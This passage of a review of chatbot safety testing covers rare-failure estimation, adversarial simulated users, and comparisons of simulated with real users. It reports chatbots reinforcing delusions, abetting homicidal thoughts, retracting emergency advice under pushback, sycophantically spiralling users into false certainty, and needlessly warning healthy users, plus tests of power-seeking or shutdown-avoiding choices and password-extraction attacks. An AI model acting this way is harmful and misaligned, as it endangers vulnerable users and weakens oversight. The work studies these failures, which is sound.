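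It is hard to be sure of that, because the total can only grow as a conversation goes on, so longer conversations will tend to have larger totals whatever the effect of the change. Li and colleagues also report that the quarter of conversations with the most total change lasted a median of 4.2 rounds, while low-risk ones lasted nearly eight or more, which suggests the opposite.

Accelerated tests assume that stress shortens a system's life (Matias and Trivedi, 2011, *Accelerated life tests and software aging*). With a chatbot, more stress may sometimes prevent the failure. A simulated user who announces a suicide plan in the first message may set off every safeguard, while one who only hints at it over two hundred messages may not. Escobar and Meeker allow for stresses that speed up failure during one part of a product's life and slow it down during another, and no single acceleration factor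 can describe the effect of such a stress.

### Finding faults without learning how common they are

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 conversations of 300 turns with hostile simulated users, and 40 end badly. The developer learns that these failures are possible and can read the transcripts to decide which ones a real user might run into. But the 4% doesn't predict how often the model will fail in real use, because nobody knows how many real users behave like the simulated ones, or how quickly the failure rate drops as users become less hostile. Most stress tests of language models are therefore useful for finding things to fix, like HALT, the engineers' test that shakes and heats a product until it breaks.

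A stress test can be used to estimate the failure rate in normal use if someone knows how failures under stress relate to failures in normal use, and OpenAI's data allow a rough attempt at this. The company keeps sets of difficult prompts from real use on which earlier models misbehaved. For each kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, relating earlier GPT-5 models' results on these prompts to their real rates after release, and used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. Replaying ordinary conversations gave a closer prediction than this method in 6 of 9 categories, including all 4 in which the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

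The difficult prompts also poorly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across several releases, again counting only changes of at least 1.5 times, they got the direction right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for replay. Engineers based their formula for motor insulation on decades of experience with one material, whereas this line is based on a few models from one company. Selection may also be part of the problem, since the prompts an old model failed on need not be the ones a new model fails on.

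### Oversampling with a correction

A tester can also include more of the real-world conversations where failures are most likely, without making any of them harsher, and correct for the oversampling afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose that 1 real conversation in 1,000 is of a risky kind, for example one in which the user mentions stopping a prescribed medicine, and that the model gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 500 of those. The overall rate is then 1 in 500,000. A tester who ran 3,000 risky conversations would expect about 6 failures, and would need 3 million ordinary conversations to see as many. To get back to the real rate, the tester multiplies the failure rate in the test by the share of such conversations in real use:

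6/3,000 × 1/1,000 = 2 failures per million conversations

If the product handles 10 million conversations a month, the forecast is 20 failures a month. Six failures is a small number, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.4 per million.

The correction is accurate only if the share of risky conversations used in it is accurate. If a news story about the medicine makes these conversations ten times as common after release, there will be about 200 failures a month instead of the forecast 20, even though the model still fails in 1 of 500 of them, as it did in the test. A developer who keeps counting the risky conversations after release can recalculate the forecast the same day, as long as people keep asking in much the same way.

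The calculation also leaves out failures in ordinary conversations. If one in a million ordinary conversations went wrong, the true total would be 3 failures per million instead of 2. The 3,000 risky conversations would not reveal these failures, and testing another 3,000 ordinary ones would have only a 0.3% chance of revealing any.

The idea predates chatbots. Jones and colleagues mention work on rare failures in self-driving cars as a forerunner of their own. A simulated road can contain far more sudden lane changes than a real one. To correct for this, the tester scales down the number of crashes, which again requires knowing how often real drivers change lanes that way.

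Oversampling also works on the model's answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show that testing one answer per question can miss failures. They put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Grading errors could account for some of that increase, since a grader that wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000 would by itself make about 63% of requests look like failures.

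Sampling 10,000 replies to every question takes a lot of compute, so the researchers make an unsafe copy of the model. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and add the difference to the copy's activity as it writes. The copy gives harmful answers much more often, so they count each one for proportionally less. If the copy writes an answer with probability 1 in 100 and the original would have written it with probability 1 in 100,000, the answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly questioning the original model. With 500 samples, they could estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures.

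Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of getting a harmful answer. The worst of its 25 rewordings had a chance of 1.5 in 1,000. The first figure is too small to confirm by direct sampling, and the researchers checked their method only on requests where 10,000 samples had produced at least one failure. But this sensitivity to wording is a problem for simulated users. If they phrase things a little differently from real people, the measured failure rate may be off by a factor of a thousand, even when they ask about the right subject.

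The method needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. In another approach, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a one-in-a-billion failure can still happen many times if a billion people run AI agents continuously. However, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, find that existing methods can return zero for the rarest events or give biased estimates.

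### Forecasting from near misses

Deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous, especially if the model is acting through real tools. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues avoids this danger by extending a line through the highest risk scores, so it does not need any actual failures.

Their method forecast how dangerous the worst query would be better than a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It guessed too low, which is the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts, and forecast the highest probability that it would choose an option such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

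All of these experiments drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same pool, so they show that the line extends to larger numbers of similar queries. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real messages marked as toxic in the public dataset WildChat. They scored each message by the probability that the model's reply would open with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

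They trace such errors to two causes besides chance. The scores may not follow a straight line beyond the test data, as with the metal springs, or the test may be missing a rare kind of query. To study the second cause, they told a small model to keep a password secret and tested it with attempts to extract the password, of which 0.32% were especially effective. A test set of 44 attempts usually contained none of the effective ones, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one, which the line fitted to the 44 did not predict. Drawing the test set only from the mildest kind of attempt more than quadrupled the squared error.

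If a model's behaviour on common queries reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no formula can forecast the rare behaviour well from the common. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. They fine-tune it (train it a little further) so that its worst failures match the forecast, which cut the forecast's squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60. Without safeguards, this training made the forecast more accurate but also raised the highest probability of leaking the password from about 0.11 to over 0.5, so the model had become more predictable partly by becoming worse. Their main method therefore ignores any training signal that would raise a score. Some scores can still rise, since they all depend on the same weights, but the highest probability of leaking a password that the model had not been trained on fell to practically zero. They have tried the method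 only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Nearly all of this work on language models concerns single replies. Angell and colleagues sketch how to extend importance sampling to whole conversations, with a simulated user writing the messages in between. The corrections for each reply are then multiplied together. If the unsafe copy is twice as likely as the original to write each of its replies, a failure after 20 replies counts as about a millionth of a failure, and a handful of unusual conversations can dominate the estimate. The estimate would also be for conversations with the simulated user, and would match the failure rate with real people only if the simulated user writes as they do.

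## Experiments with long synthetic conversations

Researchers usually have to produce long conversations themselves to study how a chatbot behaves late in them, because companies keep most real ones private and it would be wrong to lead a vulnerable person towards a crisis just to test a chatbot. Most published experiments use medical or mental-health conversations, where failures are serious and fairly easy to recognise, but a developer could test a tutor or a coding assistant in the same way.

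### Setting up the conversation

Researchers start by describing the simulated user. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three health chatbots that people already use over WhatsApp: one about children's hearing in South Africa, one for women with diabetes in Kenya, and one in India that checks whether someone can safely join a lung rehabilitation programme. They gave each simulated user a persona (lasting traits such as motives and writing style) and a scenario (the reason for contacting the chatbot that day). The persona might be a South African parent with little time, and the scenario a child who has had an ear infection and now has a stiff neck and a fever. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote the parent's messages.

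The simulated user often has an aim that the chatbot can't see. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six aims, such as getting permission for something risky, to make 30 kinds of user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all of them, with extra instructions to steer the chatbot towards a reply that would count as a safety failure.

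A simulated user can also hold back information. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split tasks such as maths problems and database queries into pieces, and GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, the user begins by asking how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user reveals only in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

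Some researchers write all the user's messages beforehand. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) used 16 scripts by a clinician. In each, the user slides from loneliness or curiosity into a delusion over 12 messages. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 messages from a stressed, isolated man who sleeps badly and grows increasingly suspicious of technology. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) began with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had played a part in severe harm. They used GPT-5 to turn these into 2,160 scripts with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, whose messages follow the clinical stages of each condition. A fixed script gives every model the same messages, which makes the models easy to compare, but the user's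 messages don't change in response to the model's replies.

Researchers also choose whether to test a finished product or the model behind it. Mittal and colleagues had their simulated users write to the chatbots' real WhatsApp numbers, so the tests included everything the operators had built around the model. Weilnhammer and colleagues used the developers' programming interfaces, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave the models no system prompt. Results from bare models may not hold for consumer apps, which add their own instructions, filters and memory.

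Testers can start deep in a conversation by prefilling the history. *SimAI* does this with a method from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the testing report Anthropic published with that model. Testers can also leave gaps between messages. Sterna and colleagues sent 30 messages, one a day, but sending them all in an hour would probably have produced much the same answers.

A simulated conversation ends when it reaches a limit or when some event occurs. Weilnhammer and colleagues allowed ten exchanges, each a user message and its reply, but the simulated user could stop sooner if it judged that the chatbot had failed. The WhatsApp tests had the same limit, but a conversation could end early if the chatbot handed the case to a clinician or the simulated user was satisfied.

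Finally, a grader scores the replies against a rubric, a written description of what counts as good or bad. In Au Yeung's experiment, GPT-4o-mini gave a reply 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it carried on without confirming or denying it, and 2 if it agreed or elaborated. People also grade inconsistently when a rubric is vague. The four psychology students who graded Sterna's transcripts at first barely agreed on whether a model had told the user to stop talking to it, because some of them also counted advice to see a professional. After the researchers defined the two kinds of advice separately, two coders agreed on 95% of a sample.

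Weilnhammer and colleagues compared their grading model with 27 clinicians. Its scores for single replies correlated with the clinicians' at 0.49, while the clinicians' scores correlated with one another's at 0.41. So the model was about as good as another clinician, but a single score from either is a rough measurement.

| Experiment | Who writes the user's messages | Exchanges per conversation | Systems tested |
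|---|---|---|---|
| Au Yeung and colleagues | A clinician, in advance | 12 | 8 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | GPT-5, in advance | About 19 on average | GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 27B, Euryale 70B |
| Sterna and colleagues | The researchers, in advance | 30, over 30 days | 15 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Laban and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, as the conversation unfolds | At most the number of pieces in the task | 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
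| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the conversation unfolds | At most 10 | 9 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4 |
| Mittal and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the conversation unfolds | At most 10 | 3 chatbots in use, each on two different models |

Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the results are more useful for judging the method than for choosing a chatbot.

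### Whether failures grow with length

In Weilnhammer's 810 conversations, the chatbots' behaviour became more concerning from one exchange to the next, and did so fastest when the simulated user was manic or psychotic. The conversations fell into four groups. Some stayed at low risk throughout, some got worse gradually, some went wrong just after the first exchange and stayed that way, and some got worse and then recovered.

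It is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from length. The simulated user was trying to provoke a failure, so its later messages may simply have been more provocative than its earlier ones. The stopping rule also matters. If a conversation ends when the chatbot fails, the failure will come near the end even if the risk was the same in every exchange. (The rule has an opposite effect too, since it removes the worst conversations from the averages for later exchanges.)

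The researchers got better evidence by branching conversations. They found the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concern, replaced it with a safer one, and continued both versions to compare them. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies in the safer branch scored about 0.4 points lower, and the gap didn't shrink noticeably. The effect is small, but it shows that one bad reply can make later replies worse, so the replies a tester writes into a prefilled history can also affect the result.

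Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, which scored 90% on average when they received the whole task at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. The drop appeared even in conversations of two exchanges. The models tended to guess the missing details, give a complete answer too early and then rely on it even after the user had supplied facts that contradicted it. To check that rewording the tasks had not caused the drop, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces as a list in a single message.

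This comparison separates the effect of the conversation from the effect of its content, which most of the mental-health experiments don't do. In a script about a person in decline, later messages come deeper in the conversation and also describe a more serious condition. These two changes can have opposite effects on a model, as Archiwaranguprok's results show. GPT-5's share of helpful replies rose as the user got worse, from 76% at the first clinical stage to 93% at the fourth. Gemma 3's rose from 44% to 68% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 36% to 49%, while Euryale, a model that hobbyists tuned for role-play, stayed at about 26%. The first three probably improved because a model recognises an open crisis more easily than early hints of one.

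The researchers report a severe decline at a fifth stage in three of the four models, but this is partly because only the homicide scripts have a fifth stage, and homicide was one of the two hardest subjects for the models. Gemma 3's share of helpful replies fell to 51% at the fifth stage, but this was still higher than its 38% across all stages of the homicide scripts. Llama 4 Maverick's share at the fifth stage was close to its average for homicide. Only Euryale did clearly worse, with 87% harmful replies at the fifth stage compared with 77% across the homicide scripts.

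The grader in this experiment could not have detected harm that accumulates over a conversation. The model under test saw the whole conversation, but the researchers gave the grader only a description of the scenario and one exchange at a time, so that its judgment of earlier replies would not influence its score for the current one. If a chatbot reassured a user for the twelfth time, the grader would not see the previous eleven reassurances.

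Sterna's script produced a similar pattern, but with long delays. Claude Haiku 4.5 began treating the man's remarks as possible symptoms on day 3, Claude Opus 4.5 on day 5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on day 6. GPT-5.1 Instant took until day 7 and GPT-5.1 Thinking until day 14, and neither ever suggested that he take a break from the chatbot. Six other models began treating his remarks as possible symptoms only between days 21 and 26, and four never did. A ten-message script could not have distinguished the seven models that changed later from the four that never changed.

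Three of the six late models changed on day 21 or 22, which suggests that particular messages set off the change rather than the number of messages before them. Sterna and colleagues ran the script only once per model, so some of the timing may also be due to chance. A tester could test this by sending the message from day 21 on its own and again after 20 harmless exchanges. If a model treats the message as a symptom in both cases, but not when it follows the first 20 messages of the script, those earlier messages delay recognition.

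Nicholls and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of conversation history. They gave five models the earlier part of a single simulated conversation and sorted 200 test items by hand. Mitchell and colleagues take the result as confirmation that accumulated context alone can lead a model into delusional replies, but even with careful coding, one conversation is a narrow basis for that conclusion.

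All of these conversations are short compared with the real cases that prompted the research. In one case that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite, a chatbot went along with a user's homicidal thoughts over more than 5,000 messages. The simulated conversations also place the warning signs much closer together. In one script, a child called Mia goes from chatting about her puppy to panicking when the chatbot doesn't answer, all within a couple of dozen messages at most. A real child might take months, with homework questions in between, and a model could easily miss signs that far apart. *Remembering Is Not Enough* tests this better because its simulated users reach a crisis after a stretch of ordinary history.

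### The same model with a different user

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best scores of the eight models in Au Yeung's experiment. It rarely confirmed a delusion, almost never helped with a harmful plan, and advised the user to seek help in about 4.6 of the 6 replies where the researchers looked for such advice. Yet in Sterna's experiment, it was one of four models that never treated the man's remarks as symptoms during the 30 days.

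The two experiments measure somewhat different things, since a model can cast doubt on a strange belief without suggesting that the person is ill. The users also differ, because those in Au Yeung's scripts end by proposing to act on the delusion, which gives the model a clear reason to object. A developer who had run only one of these tests would have formed a very different opinion of Claude Sonnet 4 depending on which one it was.

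Au Yeung and colleagues tested the effect of the user's wording by writing their scripts in pairs. Both scripts in a pair open with the same three messages, then one user states the delusion and the harmful intention openly, while the other hides them behind requests that sound reasonable. The models confirmed more delusions, helped with more harmful plans and gave less advice to seek help when the user was indirect. The more alarming user was therefore the easier test, so making the simulated user more extreme to speed up failures would have produced fewer of them.

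The model that plays the user may matter as well. In Weilnhammer's main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 for concerning behaviour, almost the lowest possible score. The simulated user and the graders were also Claude models, so the researchers tested it again with GPT-5 in both roles, and the score rose to 1.9. They conclude that the choice of Claude models did not explain Sonnet 4.5's low score, because 1.9 is still below the 3.02 of the next best chatbot. But the 3.02 came from the Claude set-up, so a fair comparison would require testing the other chatbots with GPT-5 as well.

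### Where the user's decline comes from

In all of these experiments, the researchers decide how the user changes, or leave it to a model they have chosen. This is clearest with a fixed script like Sterna's, where the user sends the same message on day 25 whether the chatbot spent day 24 urging him to see a doctor or agreeing with him. Such an experiment cannot show whether a chatbot would have helped a real man by day 6 or made him worse.

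A simulated user that reacts to the chatbot solves only part of the problem. Weilnhammer's users could change their approach in response to a reply, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote their messages to portray manic or depressed people, under instructions to look for a failure. Their later messages are evidence of how the model portrays mania. In the branching experiment, the researchers measured whether a safer reply improved the chatbot's later replies, not whether it would have helped a person.

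*SimAI* tries to make each simulated user's psychology explicit by representing it as a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside events, with arrows showing which affects which. For example, anxiety may make someone avoid talking about a problem, which leaves them more isolated and then more anxious. The networks come from 516 published psychotherapy cases, which GPT-5 expanded into 3,096 patient profiles. Some arrows are hidden at first so that the simulated person doesn't reveal everything at once, and events in the conversation can activate them.

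A small model called the Observer builds a network from a patient's profile. A second small model, the Actor, plays the patient in conversation with a simulated therapist. The Observer then tries to reconstruct the network from the transcript alone, and training favours the Actor's conversations that let the Observer do this best.

In *SimAI*'s test with 42 simulated users who had long prefilled histories, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average risk score, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then GPT-4o. The scores are useful for comparing the three models, but the training rewards the Actor for matching its network, and no step checks whether the network matches the person in the case report. *SimAI* acknowledges this and proposes testing the networks against data that follow real people over time. The Actor also learned its part in conversations with a therapist, and people may behave differently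 over months with a chatbot that doesn't set an agenda or end the session.

Another approach uses an equation instead of a language model to describe how the user changes. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who is unsure whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe. She starts out 50% confident that it is. In each round she voices an opinion at random according to her current belief, so at 60% she sides with the claim six times out of ten. The chatbot chooses between two facts, each with a 3/5 probability of pointing towards the truth.

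An impartial chatbot passes on one of the facts at random. A sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with whatever the user thinks, passes on or invents the fact that best supports what she has just said. She believes that the chatbot is impartial and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Each fact therefore multiplies her odds by

(3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5

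in the direction the fact points. She reaches 99% confidence in the wrong answer, or odds of 99 to 1, once she has received 12 more facts for it than against it, since 1.5^11 is about 86 and 1.5^12 about 130. With an impartial chatbot this almost never happens, because most facts point the right way. The chance is at most (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%.

With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, the simulated user has about a 50% chance of becoming certain of something false. Her first opinion is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the chatbot's confirmation raises her confidence in it to 60%. She is then more likely to voice the same opinion again, and a second confirmation raises her confidence to 69%. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy. Even a chatbot that flattered her in only one round in ten produced significantly more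 false certainty than an impartial one.

They also tested two remedies. Limiting the chatbot to true facts, while still letting it choose ones the user would like, led to fewer false certainties, though still more than with an impartial chatbot. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped but did not solve the problem. The warned user did worst with a moderately sycophantic chatbot because extreme flattery was easy to notice. Combining the remedies still left a risk. When the user was warned, the chatbot limited to true facts did more harm than the one that invented them, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

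The advantage of this method is that its assumptions are explicit. Chandra and colleagues chose plausible values for the starting belief, the strength of the evidence and the 99% threshold, and they say that changing these alters how often users become deluded but not which chatbots are worse. A developer could therefore use the ranking but should ignore the percentages. The experiment also doesn't account for time, so it treats rounds completed in an afternoon the same as rounds spread over three months. The simulated user has no friends, newspaper or doctor to supply other evidence.

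Chandra and colleagues go too far in describing their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. The unwarned user trusts the chatbot completely, so a stubborn person who gave its claims little weight would resist better. No number of simulated rounds can show whether real people are more like the unwarned user or the stubborn person.

### What a worst-case user is good for

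A simulated user doesn't have to be typical to be useful for finding faults. Mittal and colleagues found that their health chatbots often recognised an emergency at first but withdrew the warning when the user played the symptoms down, even though the user had given no new medical information. One chatbot agreed with a pregnant woman that her bleeding was not a problem. Another agreed with a mother that her child could wait until morning for care, although the child had an ear infection and had developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of meningitis. These replies are dangerous however common such users are, as long as a real person might write such messages, and frightened, busy and poor people have obvious reasons to play symptoms down.

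The researchers could then change the chatbots and test them again, over two to four rounds. They had to tell the simulated users to push back, because language models playing users tend to be unrealistically cooperative. Without that instruction, an "average" simulated user might never have revealed the fault. Used this way, synthetic conversations serve the same purpose as the engineers' HALT.

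Mittal and colleagues revised their grading criteria as well as the chatbots between rounds, so a better score in a later round would not by itself prove that the repairs had improved a chatbot. A chatbot can also learn to handle only the particular users in the test, which a developer can check by keeping some personas and scenarios aside until the end. UserTrace, the company behind the framework, employs Mittal and Mundhra and has an interest in their recommendation that such tests become standard practice.

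*DelusionEval* (2026), a later set of tests, notes that every model reinforced delusions in Paech's Spiral-Bench, which uses simulated conversations and a language model as grader. It adds that neither Spiral-Bench nor the other simulated tests it reviews draw on real conversations with chatbots. If every model fails, a developer still has to decide which failures to fix first, and it helps to know how often real users would cause them.

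A test made up entirely of people in decline can also easily reward the wrong fix. Au Yeung always scores more advice to seek help as better, so a chatbot that told everyone to see a psychiatrist would get full marks for it. Sterna and colleagues, by contrast, count Claude Haiku 4.5's early reaction as a separate kind of failure, because it treated the man as ill and sent him away when he had described only mild oddities.

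The harm from such overreaction depends on how rare the real cases are. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 is developing a delusion, and that a chatbot warns 95% of those users but also 2% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly warn 95 and needlessly warn about 2,000. A test that simulated only users developing delusions would miss the needless warnings. Weilnhammer and colleagues included healthy simulated users with the same six aims to confirm that the chatbots behaved worse with vulnerable ones. Researchers could also use those healthy users to count needless warnings.

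## Simulated users compared with real people

Most simulated users are language models that developers trained to be helpful assistants, so they may be more helpful than real customers, patients or students. Researchers test how much this matters by giving people and simulated users the same tasks and comparing the results.

Two of these comparisons use τ-bench, a set of 165 invented customer-service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. In one task, a customer wants to swap a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but wants to swap only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard. An AI agent that can look up and change orders has to find out what the customer wants and follow the shop's rules. It passes if the shop's database ends up correct. A language model normally plays the customer, so researchers can replace it with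 a person and keep everything else the same.

### Easier customers than real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customers, with three people attempting each task. They also had 31 language models play the customers in the same tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with one. A developer who relied on that model as a simulator would expect the agent to fail in about 22 of every 100 conversations, but it failed in about 36 of every 100 with people.

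The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by writing full, polite messages, giving their details early and rarely complaining. The differences from real people were large for GPT-4o, one of the models that played the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages that | Real people | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
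| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change approach or ask for something else instead | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed only those, and later wrote that they weren't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, in the same role, replied in whole sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and specified the item and how it wanted the refund. It finished in 3 turns, while the person took 8.

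Such differences add up over a conversation. If 29% of people's messages are very short, and messages are independent of each other, a conversation with ten customer messages has a 97% chance of containing at least one very short one. At GPT-4o's rate of 1%, the chance is about 10%. So if an agent tends to misread very short replies, the problem could show up in nearly every real conversation but in only about one in ten simulated ones.

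Zhou and colleagues combined six comparisons into a score out of 100. Four cover how customers write and react, one covers how often the agent succeeds, and one covers how customers rate it. Groups of real people compared with one another scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Except within OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, scored higher than GPT-5.

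Simulated users are also easier for chatbots to deal with than real people are outside customer service. For *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took about 1,000 real chatbot conversations on 16 subjects, from travel planning to mental health, and had seven simulators pursue the same aims. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while six of the seven simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users praised the chatbot much more often and revealed more about their invented friends, pasts and plans.

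Real job applicants mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit a CV, while GPT-4o-mini, playing an applicant, tended to ask how to improve one. A test with that simulator would mostly examine the chatbot's advice and reveal little about the CVs it writes.

Language models are too agreeable even when they play all the speakers in a conversation. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, gave three models 300 excerpts from real meetings and debates and had them write the next 30 turns. On a 1-to-10 scale of how well the speakers cooperated, the real continuations scored 5.7 and the models' scored between 8.6 and 9.9. Interruptions, misunderstandings and evasive answers almost disappeared when a model wrote all 30 turns at once. The evidence is indirect, because the speakers were talking to one another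 rather than to a chatbot, but it suggests that models make conversations too smooth in general, not only when they play customers.

### Errors that cancel out

A simulator can get the average success rate about right and still be wrong about most kinds of task. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested this on the shop tasks in τ-bench. They first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and sorted the tasks into six levels by the agent's success rate, from 0% to 100%. They then chose three tasks from each level and had people do these 18 tasks with the same agent.

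They measured the mismatch with a calibration error:

error = Σ *w*ᵢ × |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

Here *s*ᵢ is the agent's success rate with simulated users at difficulty level *i*, *h*ᵢ is its success rate with people, and *w*ᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. An error of 0 means that the two success rates were equal at every level, while an error of 15 means that the simulated rate was too high or too low by an average of 15 percentage points.

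With participants in the United States, the calibration error was 15.1, although overall success rates were fairly close, at 50.0% with simulated users and 45.2% with people. The agent never completed the hardest tasks with simulated users but completed 30.8% of them with people. On tasks it completed 60% of the time with simulated users, it completed only 39.0% with people. These two groups of tasks account for more than half of the calibration error, but their errors were in opposite directions and largely cancelled out in the average.

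Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers sorted the tasks. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row. So the agent probably failed some tasks in the 0% group by chance, and would have done better on them in a second round with the same simulated users. Luck probably also raised its success rate on some tasks in the higher groups. A fairer test would sort the tasks with one set of simulated conversations and compare people with a fresh set.

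Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by sorting tasks by their average result across all the simulators, and most of their errors were smaller. With GPT-4o as the customer, the error was 9.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1-point difference between separate groups of people. With GPT-5.1, it was 17.2 points. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for writing like a person, so a simulator can forecast success fairly well without writing like one. But the forecast covers only whether the agent completes the task, and is of little use for predicting failures in how it treats the customer.

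Changing the simulator can also change the result. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks, Seshadri and colleagues measured a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who updated the simulator between two tests could mistake the 8.9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

### Which people the simulator resembles

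The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. Calibration error was 11.7 for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Unlucky sorting cannot explain this gap, because Seshadri and colleagues compared both groups with the same simulated results. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people.

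The researchers also recruited people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Within that age group, the calibration error was 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rates did not differ significantly between countries, so the simulator can be less accurate for one population than another even when the agent serves them about equally well.

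This matters for failures that appear slowly because a product's users change. Suppose a company tests a shopping assistant with simulated users, launches it in the United States, and offers it in India six months later. The forecast from the simulation may have been accurate enough for the American customers, but it would probably be less accurate for the Indian ones.

The reasons for failure differ too. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. People caused 62.2% of the failures in their own conversations, for example by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on making the agent more accurate, and might never think to have it check whether the customer had forgotten something.

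### Why people succeeded more often in one study

The two studies drew on the same set of tasks, but their human success rates were far apart, at 63.6% and 45.2%. The designs explain much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the agent, while Seshadri and colleagues used the much older GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues also used all 165 tasks, while Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers from each level of difficulty, which gave them a larger share of very hard tasks. That choice alone lowers the success rate. When GPT-4o played both agent and customer, it completed 67.8% of all the shop tasks but only 50.0% of the 18 that Seshadri and colleagues chose.

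Zhou and colleagues also kept only conversations in which, according to a grading model, the participant had followed the instructions and answered the survey properly. This screening probably removed some failures that participants caused. It makes sense for excluding people who weren't trying, but it may also exclude some of the confusion that real customers bring.

Everyone in both studies was playing a part, so neither figure measures how often the agent would succeed with real customers. Someone who needs a refund to pay the rent may explain the problem more carefully than a participant with an invented order, or lose patience sooner.

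### How simulated users rate a conversation

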